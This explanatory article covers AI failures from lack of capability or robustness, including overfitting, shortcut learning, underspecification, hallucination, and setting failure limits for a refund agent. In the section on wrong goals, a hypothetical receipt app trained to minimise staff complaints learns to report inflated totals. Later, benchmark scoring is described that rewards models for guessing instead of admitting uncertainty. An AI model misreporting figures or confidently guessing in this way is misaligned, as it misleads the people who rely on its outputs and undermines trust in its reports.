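# Unintended harm from AI systems that lack capability or robustness, and how testing before deployment looks for it

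## What capability and robustness failures are

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause unintended harm because it does its job badly. Some systems lack the skill that the job requires. Others have the skill only in conditions like those they were developed in, and fail when the users, inputs or surroundings change. Researchers who classify AI risks group both problems under "lack of capability or robustness". The problem usually arises during development, but most of the harm comes later, once people depend on the system. Testing before release is the main chance to find the problem before then, although some systems cause harm during testing.

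### Capability, robustness and reliability

Capability is what a system can do under the conditions for which its developers built it. Testers measure it by how often the system succeeds at a defined task. For example, a phone app might read the total from a photographed shop receipt so that an employer can repay the expense. The developers try it on 100 flat, well-lit receipts, and it gets 70 totals right. The employer needs at least 98, so the app is not capable enough for the task even with the best photographs it will get.

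Robustness is how much of a system's performance remains when its inputs or surroundings change. Suppose an app reads 99 out of 100 flat receipts correctly. Staff then start photographing folded receipts with half-faded ink in the back of taxis, and the app reads only 60 out of 100 correctly. The app can do the task, but only in familiar conditions, and testing it on flat receipts didn't reveal this.

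A reliable system performs its task consistently, continues to do so when conditions change, and fails in predictable ways. Reliability overlaps with robustness, but it also requires consistent results from the same input and predictable errors. An app might read 95 in 100 receipts correctly, whether they are flat or crumpled, and still return £18.40 on one attempt and £78.40 on the next from the same photograph. Its errors might also follow no pattern, so the employer cannot tell which totals to check. An app with the same error rate that fails only on torn receipts is much easier to manage, because a clerk can handle those receipts.

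### Training data, test sets and deployment

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect many examples, called the training data, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit them. For the receipt app, the training data would be thousands of photographs, each paired with the correct total. Nobody writes a rule for what a printed eight looks like, so the developers have to find the app's limits by trying it out rather than by reading its code.

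Developers estimate a system's performance with a test set, which is a set of cases they keep out of training. They keep these cases separate because a system can do well on examples it has already seen by storing the answers. A good score on unseen cases is better evidence, but only about cases that resemble those in the test set. If the training and test photographs all came from one tidy office, a score of 99% is little evidence of how well the system will handle photographs taken in taxis. Specialists use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use.

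Deployment is when an organisation puts a system into real use. Trials come before deployment, even if they involve real customers or patients.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository's definition

The label "lack of capability or robustness" comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere maintain. It sorts 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 categories by type of harm. Category 7.3 covers "AI systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", so reliability has no separate category. According to the definition, the resulting errors can have significant consequences, especially in critical applications and in work that calls for moral reasoning.

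The fuller description in the Repository's supplement lists several reasons a system may fail. It may lack the skill for the task or have developed it poorly. It may fail on data or in conditions that its training did not anticipate, either because it never learned the skill or because it learned it in a fragile way. Noise, invalid entries or hostile inputs may cause it to make errors. Its designers may also have left a bug in it or overlooked a safeguard.

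The Repository classifies each risk by its cause as well as by its category of harm. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public website, lists three questions for this: which entity's decision or action led to the risk, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" answer for risks that are mixed or unclear.

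| Question | Answers, with their share of the classified risks |
|---|---|
| Which entity? | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

Only 1,480 of the 1,725 risks came with enough detail to classify, and the percentages appear to be shares of those, since the answers to each question add up to 100%. When Slattery and colleagues combined the three questions, 14% of the risks were ones that an AI system causes unintentionally after deployment, and 2% were ones that it causes unintentionally before deployment. Human mistakes before deployment, such as a careless choice of training data, made up another 3%.

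These figures show how often risk frameworks mention a kind of risk. The Repository has no data on how likely or severe any of the risks is. The category gets a good deal of attention, accounting for 8% of all risks and appearing in 56% of the documents. Slattery and colleagues do not call the balance between pre-deployment risks (13%) and post-deployment risks (62%) wrong, because the right balance would depend on evidence about frequency and severity that their review did not cover. They worry, however, that a heavy focus on deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development.

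### Two meanings of "before deployment"

The phrase can refer to when a flaw originates or to when someone is harmed. A developer who trains the receipt app only on flat receipts creates the flaw before release, but the employer loses money after release. If a delivery robot knocks over a passer-by during a street trial, both the flaw and the harm occur before release.

The Repository's timing question does not separate when a flaw arises from when it causes harm. The question is about when the risk occurs, but the supplement's example of a risk before deployment is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which will often hurt nobody until people use the model. The 13% of risks classed as occurring before deployment is therefore not an estimate of how much harm happens during development. That 13% also leaves out some robustness problems. Slattery and colleagues give resilience against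 attacks and distribution shift as one example of a risk with no clear time, and such entries are counted in the 25%.

They also use "deployment" in a slightly different sense from the one above. For them, it means that end users, not just developers, are using the product. A trial with real customers could therefore count as after deployment, even though the organisation running it has not yet decided whether to release the product.

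Development rarely stops at release. Slattery and colleagues point out that companies now deploy, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles, so dividing the process into before and after deployment is a simplification. An update to the receipt app in March may introduce a flaw that the January version did not have. Each update therefore has its own pre-deployment stage for testers, and last year's results may not describe the current system.

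### Misuse, wrong goals and borderline cases

Two other kinds of harm can look similar from the outside. In misuse, a person sets out to do something harmful and the system helps. For example, a fraudster might submit forged receipts, and the app would help the fraud succeed by reading them accurately. In the other kind, the system competently pursues a goal its designers did not want. If the developers trained the app to minimise complaints from staff, for instance, it might learn to round every claim up. It would then read each total correctly but report a higher one. This second kind falls under the Repository's category 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

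A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether more skill at the stated task would help. It would cure the app that misreads crumpled paper. It would do nothing about the fraudster, and it might make the app with the wrong goal more effective at inflating claims. The test does not settle everything, and several cases sit on the border:

- **Hostile inputs.** An attacker who alters an image so that a system misreads it intends harm, but the attack works because the system is not robust. The Repository mentions such inputs under 7.3 and again under its category for security attacks.
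- **Moral judgement.** Slattery and colleagues describe a healthcare system that sets the order in which patients receive treatment and gives no proper weight to justice. They treat this as a missing capability. A reader could as easily call it a conflict with human values.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The Repository generally places these under misuse, because people choose to use them. It also notes that such a weapon may fail through lack of capability or robustness and cause harm that its operators did not intend.
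- **Errors that the developer already knows about.** The Repository calls an outcome unintentional when it is unexpected. If tests show that the receipt app misreads two totals in 100 and the company releases it anyway, nobody seeks the errors, but the company certainly expects them. Testing can in this way move a harm out of the "unintentional" group without making it any smaller.

Some capability and robustness failures also fit other categories in the Repository. An app that reads English receipts well and Arabic ones badly lacks robustness, but the Repository has a separate category for unequal performance across groups, and another for false or misleading information. Its coders put each risk only in the most relevant category, so a count for 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) leaves out many failures that an engineer would recognise as the same problem.

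### How common and how serious these failures are

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents that accepts submissions from anyone, also uses the Repository's categories. In a copy from 26 July 2026, lack of capability or robustness was the largest category with 253 incidents, followed by fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with 193 and unfair discrimination with 115. It made up about a quarter of the 988 classified incidents, a total obtained by adding up the timing labels. It also made up nearly all of the 261 incidents in its wider group, which covers every kind of safety failure, including systems with conflicting goals.

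Of the 988 incidents, 958 are labelled "post-deployment" and only 22 (about 2%) are labelled "pre-deployment", compared with 13% in the catalogue of risks. One likely reason is that people outside a company seldom hear about failures in its laboratory, whereas witnesses and journalists notice failures in public use. The low number of pre-deployment incidents therefore does not show that testing is safe.

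The count has other weaknesses. An automatic process assigned the labels, and the database describes its version of the classification as provisional. That version has 23 categories and lacks the newest one, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact, so any such incident had to be put in another category. More important, the count cannot be converted into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many tasks they completed without trouble. It also gives a wrong price on a website the same weight as a death. The 253 incidents show that failures of this kind happen regularly and in public, but not that they are becoming more frequent or that an average system is likely to have one.

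The best available evidence on severity is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Experts rated the severity of risks only in their own fields, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise in capability and robustness. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

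The experts did not rank capability and robustness among the five most severe risks, which had average scores of 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. They also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards are added. That probability was above 10% for five of the 24 risks and at least 5% for the rest. Capability and robustness was not among those five, so its probability was between 5% and 10%.

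That is a high number for systems that merely work badly. One participant's written comment suggests how an expert could arrive at it: critical national infrastructure or defence systems might come to depend on fragile AI components with no fallback. The same participant thought that stress testing, fail-safe design and human oversight would reduce most of the harm to lower levels.

Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who rate their own speciality may be more worried still. The study is more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the absolute size of any one of them. Together with the incident count, the ratings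 suggest that failures in this category are frequent and mostly limited in scale, with a small chance of something far worse where much depends on a single system.

In the comments, one expert gave the main responsibility for preventing these failures to deployers, the organisations that put systems to work, because they match a system to a use. The same expert then raised the rating for developers too, arguing that they should tell deployers clearly what their models can and cannot do, but do not.

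## How development produces these failures

Developers can warn deployers only about weaknesses they know of. Several kinds of weakness arise during development without lowering the score on the usual test, so a developer can release a system in good faith and still be wrong about what it can do. The best-documented causes are overfitting and gaps in the data, shortcuts, training that leaves part of a system's behaviour to chance, scoring that rewards guessing, and errors that vary from run to run. Each leaves a sign testers can look for.

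### Overfitting and gaps in the data

A system overfits when it matches its training examples too closely, including their coincidences. Suppose the receipt app's training photographs include three receipts from one café, each for £12.50. The app could get all three right by linking the café's logo to that price, without reading the digits. It would then misread any receipt from that café for a different amount.

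Underfitting is the opposite fault, in which a system is too simple for the pattern it has to capture. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from language models, which are systems that generate text. Some early ones chose each word by looking only at the two words before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer came earlier in the sentence. If the "she" and "he" versions are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

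Developers can detect overfitting by comparing a system's score on its training data with its score on new data. An app that reads 99% of its training photographs correctly but only 80% of new ones has stored details that don't help it read new photographs. An underfitted app does badly on both sets. Developers can respond to overfitting by collecting more data or by regularisation, which usually means adding a penalty during training that favours simpler rules.

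The comparison works only while the test cases stay out of development, so developers usually set aside a separate validation set for choosing between versions. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists careless splitting of the data among 24 root causes of AI failure. A test score can be too high even if no test case enters training. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the receipt app, each able to read 90% of receipts, and keeps the one that scores best on the same 100 test photographs. Chance typically moves a score by about three points either way, so the highest score will probably be 95 or 96. The developer then reports an accuracy of 95%, and the error is discovered only when someone tries the app on new receipts.

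Gaps in the data are harder to detect because developers often split a single collection at random into training and test sets, so both sets have the same gaps, as with the photographs from one tidy office. Even when the test set includes rare cases, errors on them barely change the score. If 1% of the receipts are handwritten and the app misreads every one, the score drops by only one percentage point. Wrong labels can also go unnoticed. If the clerk who entered the totals used as the answer key always left out the tip, an app that also leaves it out will get a perfect score.

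Uneven results across groups are the usual sign of a gap. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard object-detection models detect lighter-skinned pedestrians more reliably than darker-skinned ones, which is a serious problem in a self-driving car. They point out that the fault might lie in the training data or in the measure of error that the developers chose to minimise. Testers can therefore find the problem by breaking results down by group, but they cannot identify its cause this way. They also cannot detect a group that is missing from the test set. To find missing groups, they have to compare the test set with the inputs that the system will receive in use.

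### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a rule that has little to do with the intended task but works on the training data and, unlike an overfitted rule, on similar test data the model hasn't seen. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its common name and brought together cases that researchers had treated separately.

One example is a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the image. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the system could predict pneumonia reasonably well just by identifying the hospital.

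A model can score well on an ordinary test by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose half the lung scans in a training set come from ill patients and half from healthy ones, and a scanner mark appears on 90% of the ill patients' scans and 10% of the healthy patients' scans. A model that ignores the lungs and labels a patient ill whenever the mark is present will be right 90% of the time. It will also score about 90% on a test set from the same hospitals, because the mark follows the same pattern there. At a new hospital where the mark appears on half of each group's scans, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

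Geirhos and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small neural network, the kind of adjustable program behind most current AI. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. It used position, so it easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

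Training tends to find such rules because the usual methods favour simple ones. Once one simple feature predicts the answer, the most common measure of error does little to make a network learn others. More data does not necessarily help, because most photographs of cows show grass, and most of the added ones will too. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain many shortcuts of this sort.

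The clearest sign of a shortcut is a sharp fall in accuracy when testers break the link between the accidental feature and the answer, for instance by putting the cow on a beach. Testers can also remove the information that the task is supposed to require. If a system still classifies scans well after they have blacked out the lungs, it can pass the test without reading lungs. Geirhos and colleagues mention a system that answered questions about a film without access to it. Both checks depend on somebody suspecting the right feature. Researchers found several shortcuts in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles that its designers wrote to be free of them, when they examined it after language models had begun to do suspiciously well.

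### Underspecification

In the scanner example, suppose a careful reading of the lungs were also 90% accurate. The system would then get the same test score whether it relied on the lungs or the mark, and chance would determine which it learned to use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process like this underspecified, meaning that it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source.

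The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits the data as well as a β of 0.6 with a D of 2.5 days. In the standard epidemic model, however, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 6%. The researchers found that their forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting program happened to start.

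They then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard model on the same images, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting values. They also made 30 copies of a larger model that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, distorted versions of those photographs, and separate photographs of objects in unusual settings. The figures below are average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

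| Test images | 50 standard models | 30 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The averages show a lack of robustness, and the standard deviations in brackets show underspecification. A standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images means that the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about ten points apart, compared with only half a point on ordinary images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the model that scored best on ordinary images would not have helped. The larger models did much better on every test, but their accuracy still depended on the seed.

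The problem also appeared in a medical system intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical calibration (how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy) on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one.

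D'Amour and colleagues also found that identical training can produce models that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. They trained 100 copies of a system that scores how similar two sentences are, and checked how strongly each copy linked occupations with men or women. The copies were about equally good at the task, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between their gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

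Retraining a model several times on the same data can help to diagnose a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for classifying skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' own judgement, so the best-scoring model on that data had to use them. Every retrained copy would be expected to share the fault, and the developers would need different data to fix it. If only some copies fail a changed test, a model can learn either a sound rule or a bad one from the data, and the developers can keep a copy that passes or add a requirement that rules out the others.

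Few developers could afford to train a large modern language model 50 times, so direct evidence of this kind comes mostly from smaller systems. Comparing models from different developers is cheaper but may be less revealing, because several models could share a fault and give the same wrong answer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models make increasingly similar errors as they become more capable.

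### Scoring that rewards guessing

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

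In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. The proof starts from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible statement. Anyone could therefore use it to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting those whose probability is above a certain threshold. Now suppose someone tests this sorter on a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. The result connects the two tasks:

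rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold, and standard pretraining keeps it small. The middle term is also small for a question such as someone's birth date, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. So a model that would be poor at telling true statements from false ones on a topic will also produce many falsehoods about it. A model can sort correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling has patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday.

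Kalai and Vempala found in 2024 that the rate of false statements about arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 paper extended this result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework counts a statement as a fact only if it is in the documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true.

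Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its tests keeps the second stage, in which developers refine the model for use, from teaching models to admit when they don't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks (public test sets for comparing models) they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing false claims.

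Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining to answer, so guessing is better, as it is for any chance above zero. If the test instead deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess scores an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and declining is better.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, then differ on the remaining 40. One declines them all, while the other guesses and gets 12 right. Ordinary scoring would put the guesser ahead by 72 to 60, despite its 28 false answers. With the 3-point penalty, the guesser would score 72 − 84 = −12, and the other model would still have 60.

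Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (their paper prints 2, which does not fit the formula) and 9 points for 90%. They want these penalties in the main benchmarks because an extra hallucination test would have little influence while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

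A tester can spot the problem by counting wrong answers and refusals separately instead of reporting a single accuracy figure. The tester can also vary the stated penalty for wrong answers. As the penalty rises, a model that handles uncertainty well will decline more questions and answer the rest more accurately. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still earns a better expected score than declining under the usual scoring.

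The first half of this argument is a mathematical proof, with assumptions that Kalai and colleagues state openly. The second half combines a simple calculation with a survey of benchmarks to show that the tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment to test whether changing the scoring produces a model that hallucinates less. Their list of causes also includes errors in the training text, unfamiliar questions and models that are badly suited to a task, none of which a new scoring rule would fix.

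### Errors that vary from run to run

Many AI systems include an element of chance, so the same input can produce different outputs. Statisticians split the resulting error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average output and the right answer, and variance is how widely the outputs scatter around their average. When error is measured by squaring each miss and taking the average, the two parts add up exactly:

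error = bias² + variance

Two apps read a receipt for £50. The first reads it as £56 every time, so its bias is 6, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 36. The second reads it as £44 half the time and £56 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 36 and its mean squared error is also 36. If every receipt showed the same fault, the employer could correct the first app by subtracting £6. The employer could improve the second by averaging several readings, but neither remedy would work on the other app.

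A test that runs each case once cannot distinguish these two kinds of error. An app that always reads the same 90 of 100 receipts correctly and always fails on the other ten will score 90. An app with a 90% chance of reading each receipt correctly will also score 90 on average. Testers can tell the two apart only by repeating the same cases and checking whether the same ones fail.

Hägele and colleagues, working partly through a fellowship programme at the AI developer Anthropic, measured this split in language models. D'Amour and colleagues had retrained their models to see how the results varied. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question. They then calculated the share of total error that came from variance, which they called error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, when a model's errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when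 all of the error comes from variance.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by mid-2025 and since overtaken by stronger models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about a model's attitude to AI risk. Across these tasks, the variance share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

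Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have caused this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, grouped by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than usual. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer group were much less consistent, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison does not establish that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

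The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

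Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging helps when a system only has to answer a question. It is much less useful for an agent, an AI system that takes actions, because an action such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

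Hägele and colleagues also suggested that advanced AI would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This wider conclusion was controversial. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's measure of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, and that no result from these experiments would have supported conclusions about future AI. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results have more than one possible explanation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure combines faults with different causes and remedies. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied to one critic that simple measurements predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments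 do.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become more consistent. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 20, and its replacement has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 10. Variance has risen from a third of the error to two thirds, yet the total error has fallen by three quarters and the variance itself has halved. A tester should therefore report the amounts of bias and variance as well as the share. The experiments are good evidence that one run per case is a poor guide to how these models fail, but much weaker evidence about the goals of future systems.

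### Procedural causes

Schnitzer and colleagues, of Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, sort root causes partly by how developers can deal with them. Developers can measure and reduce technical causes, such as overfitting, by known methods, sometimes automatically. Procedural causes lie in what people decide, or fail to do, while they build the system. Schnitzer and colleagues label 11 of the 24 causes technical and 10 procedural. They label the other three, including discrimination and privacy, socio-technical, meaning that measuring them requires a judgement about social values.

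The procedural causes include choosing an unsuitable type of model, picking a measure of success that does not reflect the job, trusting a poor source of data, and keeping no record of decisions. Scores do not reliably reveal these mistakes. Suppose a developer deletes 400 blurred receipts because they look like bad examples, then splits the remaining data into training and test sets. The app's results improve on both sets. Unless the developer recorded the deletion, later readers of the results cannot tell that the app was never trained or tested on blurred receipts.

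For this reason, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend justifying each such choice in writing and having a second person check the justification. Many of the technical faults described above also begin with a choice, such as splitting the data at random, or training the model once and trusting the result. Rewarded guessing does too, because the scoring program works as its designers intended and the problem is what they chose to reward.

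Schnitzer and colleagues illustrated their method with a system that detects dangerous electrical faults in power grids, which can start wildfires. In four hours of interviews, they discussed four possible causes of failure with the lead data scientist and a specialist in the field. They ruled out discrimination because the data were only voltage and current readings. They kept sensor noise and changes in the data over time and between places, since grids in different climates produce different readings. The exercise shows that a team can apply the method in an afternoon, but it was simulated and did not measure whether the finished system failed less often. The case for written justifications still rests on reasoning rather than on a comparison of projects with and without them.

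## Deciding what the system must do, where, and how often it may fail

The most important decision to put in writing is what the system has to achieve. This decision comes before any test, because a score means little until someone has said which failures matter and how many are tolerable. For example, an AI agent might handle refunds for an online shop by reading a customer's message, looking up the order, deciding what the shop's policy allows and sending the money. If it handles 50,000 requests a month and gets 99.5% of them right, it makes 250 mistakes. The shop loses $1,250 a month if each mistake is a refund that is $5 too high, but $225,000 if each is an unjustified refund of $900.

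Each month, the shop, which operates the agent, will tolerate at most five wrong refunds above $500. Its limit for severe failures is therefore 5 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

### The task and the operating conditions

The requirement "issue refunds correctly" is too vague to test. A usable version would require the agent to pay what the written policy allows, refuse when it allows nothing, and pass the case to a clerk when the records are missing or contradictory. A tester can then mark a handover as right or wrong, like any other decision.

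Some tasks are impossible with the data available. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a study of 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021, argues that predicting crime is one such task. Police records depend on which crimes victims report and where officers patrol, so a system can match the records closely and still predict crime poorly. The refund agent has a similar problem if customers claim that parcels never arrived and the shop keeps no delivery records. The shop has to start keeping those records or exclude such claims from the agent's task.

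The operating conditions are the stated range of users, inputs, places and tools for which a system is meant to work. For the refund agent, they might be messages in English or Spanish about orders from the past year, with access to the order database and the payment system. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from Europe's main standards bodies, uses a broader term, "intended purpose", which includes the conditions of use that a provider describes in its instructions and sales materials. If the provider advertised refunds "in any language", it would therefore have to test languages other than English and Spanish. The draft also covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee.

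Actual use can differ widely from the stated conditions. Raji and colleagues cite records showing that Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. A test on suitable pictures alone would not have covered those searches.

### Failures, grades and tolerable rates

Operators who easily notice errors that cost them money can still miss errors that harm other people. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in the UK. The company classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Raji and colleagues present this as a system designed without protections against false accusations.

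The refund agent's list should therefore include refusing a valid claim as well as paying an invalid one. The shop might grade the failures like this:

| Grade | Failure | Most per month | Limit per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Wrong refund above $500 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Moderate | Wrong refund of $50 to $500, or refusal of a valid claim for $50 or more | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Minor | Wrong refund or wrong refusal below $50 | 500 | 1 in 100 |

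A wrongly refused claim counts as a moderate failure even when the claim is large, because the customer can appeal and a clerk can still pay it. A payment to the wrong person is harder to reverse.

With these limits, a less accurate agent can pass while a more accurate one fails. An agent with 5 severe, 50 moderate and 495 minor failures makes 550 mistakes, so it is right 98.9% of the time and passes. The agent that is right 99.5% of the time fails if 20 of its 250 mistakes are severe.

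The tolerable number of mistakes depends on what the shop can afford, how often its clerks make the same mistake, and whether anyone can undo the harm, so nobody can calculate it from the technology alone. The shop should also ask who bears each loss, since it may find it easy to tolerate mistakes when the losses fall on customers.

The shop also has to specify which requests the limit is a share of. If 1,000 of the 50,000 requests concern purchases above $500, five severe failures are 1 in 10,000 of all requests but 1 in 200 of those about large purchases. The shop uses all requests, because the agent could also fail severely on a small purchase, for example by paying $900 on a $9 order.

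A limit of five a month can mean an average or a maximum, and the shop here means the average. If severe failures occur independently at exactly 1 in 10,000 requests, the average is five, but the count will exceed five by chance in about 38% of months. To stay at or below five in 95% of months, the agent would need to average about 2.6, or roughly 1 in 19,000 requests. A single fault that affects many orders at once, such as a wrong exchange rate, would produce much worse months than calculated here.

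### Metrics, pass marks and who may change them

A metric is the exact rule for counting. Suppose the policy allows $600 and the agent pays $620. The shop has to decide whether that is a wrong refund above $500 or an error of $20. The shop in this example uses the size of the payment, which is stricter and easier to check. It also adds up all payments on one request, so three wrong payments of $200 count as one of $600.

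The pass mark is the test result that the shop will accept as evidence that the agent meets the limit. It differs from the limit because an agent could get through a short test without a severe failure by luck. The number of test requests needed is a separate calculation. The shop should fix the metric and the pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards it's easy to find some measure on which the agent did well, or to decide that a bad result didn't matter. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

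A pass mark applies only to the settings used in the test. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product, with its default settings, on members of the US Congress. The product wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon's blog posts and campaigns had used 80% or 85%, and that at least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default. The written requirement for the refund agent should name its model version, instructions and tools.

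Someone also needs the authority to change the limits. CEN-CENELEC's draft makes management responsible for the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and expects a written test plan. In the shop, the finance director would be a better choice than the manager whose launch date depends on the result. Each change needs a date and a reason, and any change made after a failed test requires a new test on fresh requests. The same applies if the shop narrows the operating conditions so that the agent passes.

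### Adding a person who approves large refunds

The limit of five applies to wrong refunds that customers actually receive. If a clerk must approve every refund above $500, the agent can propose more wrong ones, as long as the clerk stops enough of them:

agent's limit = overall limit ÷ (1 − share of errors the clerk catches)

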